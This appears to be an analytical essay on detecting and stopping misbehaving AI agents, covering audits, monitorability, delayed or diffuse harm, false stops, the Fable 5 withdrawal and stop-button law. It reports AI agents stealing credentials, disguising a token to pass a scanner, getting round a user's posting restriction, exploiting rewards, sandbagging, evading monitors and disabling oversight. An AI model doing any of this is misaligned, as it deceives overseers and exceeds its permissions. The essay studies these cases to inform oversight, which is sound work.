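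On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI first contacted the company, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents on its own systems, but nothing yet suggested a connection to the Hugging Face intrusion.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. By comparing evidence, the companies connected the effects Hugging Face had seen with the actions, some of which OpenAI had seen.

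Developers can make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent by giving each agent its own credentials. OpenAI had let many workloads share one credential for the server that supplied their software, so it was impossible to tell from the credential alone which agent had used it. Separate credentials would have helped at first, but less once the agents began stealing and sharing other credentials.

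If operators know that one of a thousand copies of an agent is doing harm, they can stop all thousand without identifying which one it is. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. A broad halt saves time but disrupts more work. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares such a halt to closing an entire assembly plant because one machine has a fault.

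Operators can find a rogue agent without knowing how much harm it has done. IT Brew cites a survey of IT leaders in which 90% were confident they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to gauge its impact within minutes. The survey came from WanAware, which sells monitoring products, and it records what respondents believe rather than how they perform.

### Bumpers

These delays would matter less if developers noticed a problem with the model before it did any harm. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan for doing this with early AI systems that match human experts in some important fields.

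Developers would train a model and audit it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training, change something and try again. They would release the model only once the warning signs had stopped, and would then keep monitoring it as a second set of safeguards.

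The plan depends on the premise that if such a system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this first. Mateusz assumes that a system's effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and Anthropic assumes something similar about the faults that would produce those effects. An audit before release has a large practical advantage because it can take weeks without any harm growing.

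Anthropic reported that in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, its staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to exploit its reward, so they discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier version.

Many audits help only if they fail independently. If six independent methods each miss 30% of dangerous models, fewer than one in a thousand gets past all six. Six methods that all miss the same models would still miss 30%.

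Later in 2026, by Anthropic's own admission, its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its cybersecurity incidents revealed. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered the first of these incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, not because of its own monitoring. The incidents are evidence against relying on the present audits, but they do not refute the premise, which concerns unrecoverable harm.

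Repeated retraining also makes it more likely that a faulty version will pass the audits by chance. Suppose retraining never fixes the underlying fault, and each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing every audit. Within 14 attempts, it is more likely than not that one will pass, and developers would release it believing they had fixed the fault. Anthropic acknowledges this selection effect. It thinks developers with excellent audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much trouble, but that with only two or three audits, a handful of attempts could be enough for a faulty version to pass.

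Anthropic also expects the plan to become unreliable for systems that are substantially better than humans at reasoning about AI safety, because they might evade the audits in ways that no human tester would think of. It would rely on capability tests, attempts to defeat the audits, and warning signs from earlier models to tell when systems are reaching that level.

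## Harms that are hidden, delayed or spread thin

Anthropic's plan to take warning from earlier models makes sense if weak systems fail in small ways before strong systems fail in large ones. Interruption similarly depends on operators being able to see harm before it becomes unacceptable. If they can't, they will be too late however quickly they act.

### Small failures before large ones

One reason to expect a warning is that AI may improve gradually. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. If so, developers can test each generation, learn what their safeguards miss and strengthen them before the next one. For example, they can secure a test environment before models become able to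 copy themselves out of it.

The assumption allows for surprises if they are small, rare and narrow. A model may suddenly get better at a task, but it should not go from hopeless to reliable in one step. Surprises have to be rare enough for developers to handle each one with reasonable effort. A jump in one skill is less worrying than a jump in all of them, because most real tasks need several skills and the weaker ones will limit what the model can do.

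Google DeepMind has reasonable evidence for this. It cites Grace and colleagues, who searched the history of technology and found some sudden leaps but concluded that one in AI was fairly unlikely. Average scores across many tests are also fairly predictable. Owen forecast them to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power, and Gadre and colleagues came within one point for a model trained with 20 times as much. On individual tasks, Google DeepMind found only a few cases where a model leapt from guessing to more than 90% correct. The two it describes followed roughly tenfold increases in the computing power used for training, a larger step than developers usually take.

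Steady progress on individual steps can lead to sudden success at a long task. Suppose an attack has 20 steps that must all work. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks. At 90% it will complete 12%, and at 99% it will complete 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many apparent leaps come from counting only complete successes, and that progress looks smoother when testers give partial credit. Google DeepMind replies that complete success is often what people care about, which is certainly true of an attack. A developer who measures the individual steps gets much more warning than one who waits for successful attacks.

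Google DeepMind does not assume that capabilities will grow smoothly over calendar time. If AI takes over much of AI research, capabilities could leap within months while still growing smoothly relative to research effort. Google DeepMind expects AI to speed up safety work too. That would help with the parts AI can do, but a board or regulator may need as many weeks as before to reach a decision.

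According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, so it treated early systems with great caution, for example by initially withholding GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it releases each one partly to learn how to make the next one safe. It calls this policy iterative deployment.

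The policy had a clear success in 2026. OpenAI had given only some of its staff access to the long-running model that disguised an access token to get past a scanner, and this limited use exposed that failure and others that no earlier test had caught. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, but a public benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and restored access under closer monitoring.

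Critics doubt that iterative deployment will always work. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Fortune (2025) that it works best when releases are frequent and change little, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from earlier ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, warned that gradual releases could expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers had fixed it. His concern applies less to OpenAI's long-running model, because only a limited group inside the company had access to it.

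Even if capabilities grow smoothly, visible harm may not grow with them. Harm will prompt people to intervene early only if a system that can do a little damage actually does some, the damage shows soon, and somebody considers it serious enough to act on.

### Systems that wait

Suppose an AI system has goals its developers would not accept, and it can predict that they will retrain it if it acts on those goals. It does best by cooperating while it is weak, but no longer needs to once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this change of behaviour the treacherous turn. Before the turn, the system may behave better as it becomes more capable, so developers who judge it by its past behaviour will be most confident in it when the danger is greatest.

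Fast operators are no help against a system like this, because it causes no visible harm until it can prevent a halt.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a related argument about warning shots, which are limited, visible failures that alert people to a larger danger. He expects weaker systems to provide some, because they are worse at predicting when people will catch them. He thinks it is better for warning shots to come early, when the failures are easier to control and people have longer to respond. But if more capable systems misbehave only in ways people would not detect, warning shots will become rarer even if developers have not solved the underlying problem.

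Developers can make harms harder to detect when they train a system not to misbehave. Carlsmith gives the example of penalising a system for lying. The system may learn not to lie, or it may learn only to avoid the kinds of lies its developers detect. The number of detected lies falls in both cases.

This can happen without any planning by the system. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and continue outside it, because the procedure selected for passing the test rather than for replicating slowly.

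A fall in recorded misbehaviour can therefore mean that a model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Gizmodo quotes Astra's safety card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

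Some invented numbers show why the flags alone cannot settle whether Astra is safer:

| | Serious violations | Share that monitors catch | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older model** | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| **Newer model, if it misbehaves less** | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| **Newer model, if it is harder to monitor** | 100 | 45% | 45 |

There are good reasons to think that Astra does misbehave less. The evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI's monitors review the model's actions as well as its reasoning, so they should still catch some violations that its reasoning does not reveal. The share of violations they catch in ordinary coding work would have to have halved to explain the whole drop in flags. But if that share fell at all, the improvement is smaller than the drop in flags suggests.

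OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be a risk mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. That limit may not last, given how much Astra can already solve without writing out its reasoning.

Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried more about the example Astra sets than about Astra itself. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing internally before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would adopt and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

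Osogami's worry that an agent might recognise a test is realistic, since Perez notes that models in experiments on misbehaviour often suspect they are being tested. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI tries to address this by replaying earlier conversations with a new model and observing how it responds. OpenAI says this makes models less likely to recognise an evaluation and gives better estimates of how they will behave after release.

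Realistic tests have limits, however. Carlsmith points out that a system usually has more influence over the world after deployment than during testing, and that a sophisticated system might recognise this difference. Testers can't responsibly give a system a real chance to seize a power grid, however convincing they make the simulation.

Running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem, just as extra audits add nothing if they all miss the same models. A comment in a LessWrong discussion, *Making your mental contents look innocuous while maintaining their semantic content*, sets a limit on how much such tests can show. Let s be the probability, before testing, that the system is safe, and m the probability that it is unsafe but imitates a safe system well enough to pass every test. If it then passes them all,

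probability that it is safe = s / (s + m)

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of being safe (s), a 10% chance of being unsafe but able to pass every test (m), and a 30% chance of being unsafe and failing at least one. Passing every test raises the probability that it is safe from 60% to about 86%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would not raise it further. Developers who want more confidence need evidence that makes successful imitation of a safe system less likely.

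The best reply to the fear that AI systems will hide harms is that a system has to be bad at deception before it is good at it. Carlsmith agrees that early systems would probably deceive people in crude ways, much as young children tell lies that adults easily see through. He also cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would presumably not go on building systems that keep failing in the same horrible way. Experience so far supports Garfinkel's claim that people will notice problems early. Perez describes experiments in which researchers caught models disabling oversight and then denying it.

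That knowledge protects people only if they don't assume the problem is solved when incidents later stop. The period of clumsy deception could also be short. Carlsmith suggests that a system may need very similar understanding to see why power is useful and to avoid getting caught.

Developers can get better evidence by testing their monitors against a capable model that is trying to evade them. If the monitors still catch it, a lack of alarms in ordinary use is much more reassuring. Astra's results are mixed. It escaped detection when OpenAI had it deliberately underperform on evaluations, and it could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks.

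Knowing why a model's behaviour improved also helps. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This is better evidence than a fall in the number of flags, because developers know what they fixed and can check whether the improvement extends to tasks they did not train on.

### Effects that come late

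Harm can also go unnoticed without any deception. Suppose a coding agent introduces a security flaw into a popular program in January, and criminals first exploit it in June. Operators who halt the agent in June are five months late, because thousands of companies have already installed the program.

In 2017, investigators found a piece of malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its creators designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. Perez says the investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Without that shutdown, the first sign of trouble might have been an emergency in which the safety system failed. People wrote Triton, but an AI agent with access to a plant's software could leave a similar flaw behind.

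The timing condition shows how much such a delay matters. Let L be the time between an action that will cause harm and the visible effect of that action. If harmful actions multiply at rate g, then by the time the visible harm reaches V, the harm already on its way is V × e^(g × L). Operators are in time only if

R ≤ ln(U/V) / g − L

The right-hand side is the window minus the delay. The condition is the same as the earlier one for harm that continues after a halt, with m = e^(g × L).

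If the number of people infected with a disease doubles every three days, it grows from 10 to 10,000 in about 30 days. Health officials who notice the disease when 10 people have symptoms, and want to stop it before 10,000 people catch it, therefore have about 30 days if symptoms appear immediately. They have about 25 days if symptoms take five days to appear. If symptoms take 40 days, more than 100,000 people are already infected when the tenth person falls ill, and the total passed 10,000 about ten days earlier.

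This differs from the detection delay in the last section, which a company can shorten by hiring more people to read its alerts. More staff will not help while the harm has produced nothing for them to notice.

Delayed harm is also a problem for iterative deployment, which depends on learning from the current system before building the next one. If a company releases a new model every two months and a type of harm takes a year to appear, it will have released six more models, all of which may have the same fault, before it learns about the harm from the first.

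Google DeepMind expects developers to use AI systems to help align their successors, a process it calls bootstrapping. It warns that a misaligned system could sabotage this research, and that the sabotage might be hard to detect because the research is new and may be hard to verify. The damage might then appear only in a later system, when stopping the system that caused it would achieve little.

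However, people may still be able to find the cause of a delayed harm early. A blood test that detects the infection after five days would give the officials 25 days to respond, even if symptoms took 40. Similarly, a company can search its code for flaws without waiting for an attack. The delay even helps in this case, because the company can remove a flaw before anyone exploits it.

The company still needs to know whether its search works. Suppose it secretly adds 20 flaws to a copy of its code and asks reviewers to look for problems. If they find 18 of the planted flaws and no others, the original code probably contains few flaws of that kind. If they find only two planted flaws, finding no others is weak evidence that the original code is sound. The test is less informative if an agent has introduced flaws that are subtler than the planted ones, as a capable agent might do deliberately.

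A period without incidents is good evidence of safety only if it lasts longer than harms take to appear. Three months without an incident should reassure a company about harms that appear within weeks, but hardly at all about those that take a year. With a new kind of system, nobody may know how long harms take to appear, so it is especially valuable to search directly for their causes.

### Steps too small to stop

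People can see every part of a harm and still fail to stop it, because no single part seems serious enough. Perez gives the example of an ordinary assistant, widely used with little supervision, that gradually strays from its assigned task through steps that each seem reasonable.

Quiet failures like this may be more common than dramatic ones. Perez cites a test by Chen and colleagues that used realistic, harmless situations. Models showed misaligned behaviour in 26% of cases where the motive was to save effort and 16% where it was to avoid shutdown. Dramatic misbehaviour was far more common in other experiments, which put models under extreme pressure.

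A monitor that follows a single agent's whole session, like the one OpenAI built, may detect drift in that agent's behavior, but it can miss harm spread across thousands of separate users.

Suppose a billing assistant overcharges three million customers by $4 a month each, and customers start to complain once they have lost $20. The first complaints arrive after five months, when the total loss is $60 million. If v is the loss at which one person complains and n is the number of people affected equally, then

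V = n × v

The more widely a harm is spread, the larger it is by the time anyone notices. The company could have found the error in the first month by comparing its total revenue with what it should have charged, a difference of $12 million. Adding up small harms is therefore a good defence when they have a common unit and someone is responsible for the total.

Harm to a whole society is harder to add up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, through an overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived. In the timing condition, each disruption lowers U, the unacceptable level, for the next one. Operators who stop every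 incident at the same size might therefore eventually find that this size has become unacceptable.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control gradually, even if no AI system plots against them. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over enough of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The losses can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers might use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

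Humans could lose power over what happens in the world without any single AI system ending up in charge. Carlsmith, discussing many AI systems that compete and cooperate, compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no such power even though no one person or institution rules the world.

An organisation can lose the ability to go back to human staff without noticing. Suppose a benefits office replaces 3% of its remaining caseworkers with AI each year. It can hire and train new caseworkers equal to 5% of its original staff each year, and if it had to stop using the AI, it would need to restore its human service within three years. It can therefore replace up to 15% of its original staff and still recover in time. It passes that limit in the sixth year. Claimants may notice nothing, and that year's cuts are slightly smaller than the first year's.

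The danger is the growing response time. The office could reverse any one year's cuts within months, but it could no longer reverse all of them together in time. Although nothing has gone wrong yet, the office has left what control theory calls the recoverable set.

The best reply is that slow harms give people plenty of time to act. If a harm takes 30 years to grow from noticeable to unacceptable, even a political process that takes ten years is fast enough. People can also track slow changes through statistics, and they may welcome some of the changes. For example, an office that handles claims faster and more fairly with fewer staff has not obviously harmed anyone. The dispute is largely about whether people would object to a harmful trend before they lost the power to reverse it.

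Fixed baselines and practice runs would provide evidence about that. The office could compare its staffing with the year before AI arrived, since each year's cuts look small against the year before. It could also run without AI for a week every year and record how much work gets done. If people can still do the work, the office can still stop using AI. If they get less done each year, the office has found a hidden loss while it may still be able to repair it. On a larger scale, Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure how much influence people retain over the economy, culture and government.

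Good measurements do not guarantee that people will act in time. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, it began to receive attention at the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. Despite decades of warning, people took too long to decide what to do, and emissions continued to make the problem worse. Carlsmith acknowledges that harms from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace to their source, which could make people act sooner.

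## Deciding to stop: attention, authority and law

People are slow to act on large, gradual harms such as climate change, but they also fail to stop harm happening a few steps away, even when a working switch is within reach.

More than a dozen people walked past the man caught in the Somerville escalator, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). The inspector on duty was working through the checklist for opening the station. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that the first emergency call came about 18 minutes after the fall. Two riders noticed the harm and tried to help by pulling at him, but neither pressed the emergency stop button.

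Indifference is a poor explanation. Perez cites Philpot and colleagues' study of security footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. People also responded better to later escalator accidents. After the death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator caught a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, and WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports only a hand injury. In June, passers-by had stopped another escalator that caught someone's clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). The video of the death had been in the news since May, so the campaign may not be the only reason for the improvement.

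Training and clear rules don't guarantee a stop either. When an aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, for instance because it is too fast, the pilot is supposed to abandon the landing and go around. Pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. They have the skill, the authority and a working aircraft, but most unstable approaches presumably still end in a safe landing, so pilots learn from experience that carrying on works. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are difficult to ignore.

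AI operators also sometimes leave a system running when they could stop it. Perez coded a set of AI incidents, and in about a third of those where nothing stopped the system, someone could have stopped it but did not.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Perez, drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, notes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that seldom needs them. People also show automation bias, deferring to a machine even when it is wrong. Others show the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, and overrule a machine that is right. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore just replace one kind of mistake with the other.

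A reviewer's declining vigilance can cancel much of the benefit of a safer agent. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of an agent's requests is harmful, and that a reviewer who handles 100 requests a day catches 90% of the harmful ones. Over 100,000 requests, 10 harmful ones get through. The developer then makes the agent ten times safer. The reviewer now meets a harmful request about once every 100 working days instead of once every ten, loses the habit of looking, and catches only 30%. Over the same number of requests, seven harmful ones still get through, so making the agent ten times safer has reduced the harm by less than a third.

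Perez describes something similar in sabotage experiments, where AI models undermined the people who were supposed to catch them. The models succeeded as much because the evaluators became inattentive and trusting as because of their own skill.

Even an attentive operator can misread an alarm. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, warned the control room of high pressure. The staff blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensate, mostly water, that collected in the vent pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. People who review AI agents will also develop familiar explanations for alarms, such as a badly configured tool or an oversensitive monitor, and these will usually be correct.

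Lawmakers often rely on human oversight despite these weaknesses. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Perez, Green concluded that such policies make the algorithms look legitimate by promising a check that people cannot perform. The overseer may also become what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a system without controlling it. That gives a company a reason to keep a person in the process even if that person cannot intervene effectively.

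Green's conclusion is a strong objection to using a human reviewer as the main safeguard, but a weaker one to interruption in general, because a machine can stop first and call a person afterwards. Perez points out that certified flight-control systems can already take control away from pilots. An automatic stop does not depend on a person staying attentive, though people still have to deal with whatever it does not measure.

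### What a false stop costs

Sometimes a person who hesitates is right to do so, because stopping has a cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and C the cost of stopping if it is not. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose it takes an hour to investigate an alarm, and pausing the agent for that hour costs the company $2,000 if the alarm is false. If the alarm is real and the harm doubles every 12 minutes, it will grow from $10,000 to $320,000 during the investigation. Pausing first prevents $310,000 of harm, so the company should pause if there is more than about a 0.6% chance that the alarm is real. If the harm instead grows by a steady $10,000 an hour, the company should pause only if the chance is above about 17%. An alarm with a 5% chance of being real therefore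 justifies a pause when the harm keeps doubling, but not when it grows steadily.

The earlier example of a monitor that raises 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day shows why such a policy is hard to maintain. If every true alarm concerns harm of the fast kind, pausing for every alarm prevents $3.1 million of harm a day and costs $2 million in false stops, a net saving of $1.1 million. But only the $2 million appears in the accounts, because the prevented harm never happened, so a manager looking for savings may well abolish the pauses.

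The person deciding whether to stop the agent also faces different consequences from the company. Suppose an engineer expects one bad week at work if she stops the agent for a false alarm, and only three if she fails to stop a real harm, because her colleagues will share the blame. She will then stop the agent only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 25%, although the company would want her to stop it at 0.6%. The company can narrow the gap by promising not to punish honest mistakes, or by writing down in advance which alarms require a pause. It can also make false stops less disruptive, for example by giving her a way to pause one agent without halting the other thirty-nine.

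Organisations can also misjudge how the harm from needless stops compares with the harm from failing to stop. Washington's transit authority used to avoid publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. The fear of pranks is reasonable. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. But the average delay was about 19 minutes, and most passengers would probably accept many such delays to save one life.

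False stops can be much more expensive when a government orders them for a whole industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, criticising the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, and the department issued a second order with the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Nobody knows whether another rig would have blown out, so we still can't tell whether this was a false stop. Anyone estimating H from past stops has the same problem.

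Regulators had a clearer case in March 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, having let it keep flying after the first. They acted before anyone had established the cause, which turned out to involve a design flaw. China acted first, Europe followed a day later, and the United States, the last of the main aviation regulators to act, followed a day after that. With hundreds of lives at risk, a modest probability that the planes shared a fault was enough to justify a very costly stop.

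### Four questions for any stop

A good decision rule is no use if the person applying it has no power to stop the system. Perez sets out four questions that anyone designing a stop has to answer. They are listed below with his answers for an escalator and for an AI agent:

| Question | Escalator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **What can people stop?** | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Parts of the system, while other parts may keep running |
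| **Who may stop it?** | Anyone present | Developer, deployer and infrastructure company, each for its own part |
| **What evidence justifies stopping?** | A hazard that anyone nearby can see | Mostly whatever the company itself decides, and the system may corrupt it |
| **Whose knowledge counts?** | Any bystander's | Unsettled, with knowledge divided among developer, deployer and user |

Perez calls the four dimensions technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing. Engineers have worked mainly on the first. The other three concern institutions, and a gap in any of them can leave a working switch unused.

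The person who sees a hazard often lacks the authority to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. An AI company could do the same. A support worker who reads customers' complaints may be the first to suspect that an agent is misbehaving, but at present she may be able to tell only her manager, who may have no one to pass the report to.

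Victorian railways gave more people the authority to stop a train. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including guards and gatekeepers, to carry detonators, small charges that exploded when a train ran over them. A driver who heard one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The company had made the decision in advance, so the driver did not have to judge whether the warning was justified.

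An equivalent rule for AI agents would let any employee pause an agent and keep it paused until someone qualified cleared it. Under the decision rule, this makes sense where a pause causes little disruption and harm could grow quickly. It would be a bad rule for an agent that is dangerous to stop suddenly.

The company would also need to check who is giving the order. Perez describes a stranger who only had to change his display name to match the owner's to get an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator's privileges. An attacker who can impersonate an operator can stop an agent to cause harm, so the power to pause an agent should not include the power to erase its files or take it over.

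People who raise an alarm need to know that somebody has received it. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm used between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage on a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers used the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but the passengers took a serious risk because nobody told them it had worked.

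### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order raised all four questions. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, but the company could only turn the models off for everyone. It also had to involve other companies. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, to revoke access in every region. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for internal tools and software that called the models automatically.

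The government's authority came from export controls, which it had apparently never used before to restrict a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review. An executive order signed a week earlier expressly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models. According to Perez, the government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. Anthropic complied but objected to the process. Days earlier, it had called for a government power to block dangerous models, and it wanted a law requiring that such a power be used transparently and on the basis of technical facts.

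The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and produce code that exploited them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the method, but said it revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. A longer version of the statement, printed in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), adds that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

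Anthropic mainly argued that H in the decision rule was small. If an attacker can get the same help from another public model, withdrawing Fable prevents little harm, even if the bypass is real. This is a good argument if the bypass exposed only what the demonstration showed. But the government may have feared that the same method would unlock more, and then waiting for proof could have been a mistake. Because the government disclosed no specific finding, outsiders cannot tell whether withdrawing Fable was a sensible precaution or a false stop.

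It was also unclear whose knowledge should settle the matter. Anthropic pointed out that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But testing cannot prove that no bypass exists, and Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find one eventually. No independent body had the job of deciding between the company's tests and the Amazon researchers' discovery, and the company and the government negotiated the answer themselves.

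Trusted US organisations regained access to Mythos first, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the bypass. ITPro reports that the company expects the new safeguards to flag more harmless requests by mistake. Some of the disruption from the stop has therefore continued since the models returned, as many small false stops.

The episode is good evidence that a government can get a widely used model withdrawn quickly when a cooperative company controls access to it. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because nobody had to halt an agent in the middle of an attack. The government has also obtained delays without issuing an order. That same month, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, on the basis of voluntary agreements.

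### What the law requires

The European Union has gone further than the United States in putting requirements for stopping AI systems into law. Article 14(4)(e) of its AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to make interruption possible through a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26(5) requires the organisation that uses the system to suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines.

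Perez finds that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence is enough and when the system may resume. Suppose a bank clerk suspects that the bank's loan-scoring system has started rejecting people because of where they were born. The bank must have a way to stop the system, but the Act does not settle whether the clerk's suspicion gives the bank "reason to consider" a risk, or whether she has to convince a manager who has seen none of the cases. The bank would be wise to settle both points in its own procedures before such a case arises.

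These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The law on stopping AI systems is less developed elsewhere. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Korean law provides for the emergency shutdown of intelligent information services, but only when an agency requests it. In the United States, no law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown",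 but the governor vetoed it.

The survey also covers the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Perez found no commitment in them to design for interruptibility, and no provision for halting a running model. OpenAI's newer targets for pausing suspicious activity within its own systems partly fill that gap, but OpenAI can change them at any time.

The figure of seven out of forty understates the law's strength, because governments can also use powers that were not written for AI. The Fable order is one example. In another, California used its ordinary control over vehicle permits to suspend Cruise's driverless taxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Such powers work well when the AI system needs a permit or is part of a product that is already regulated. A general-purpose agent working through a browser may have no such regulator.

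Existing powers also differ in speed. The US aviation regulator can ground aircraft immediately and let a court review the decision later. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the labour secretary must first get a court order. A law can also set a deadline in advance. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. The victim does not need to go to court, which would take much longer, but copies of an image can still spread widely in two days.

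### The AI Kill Switch Act

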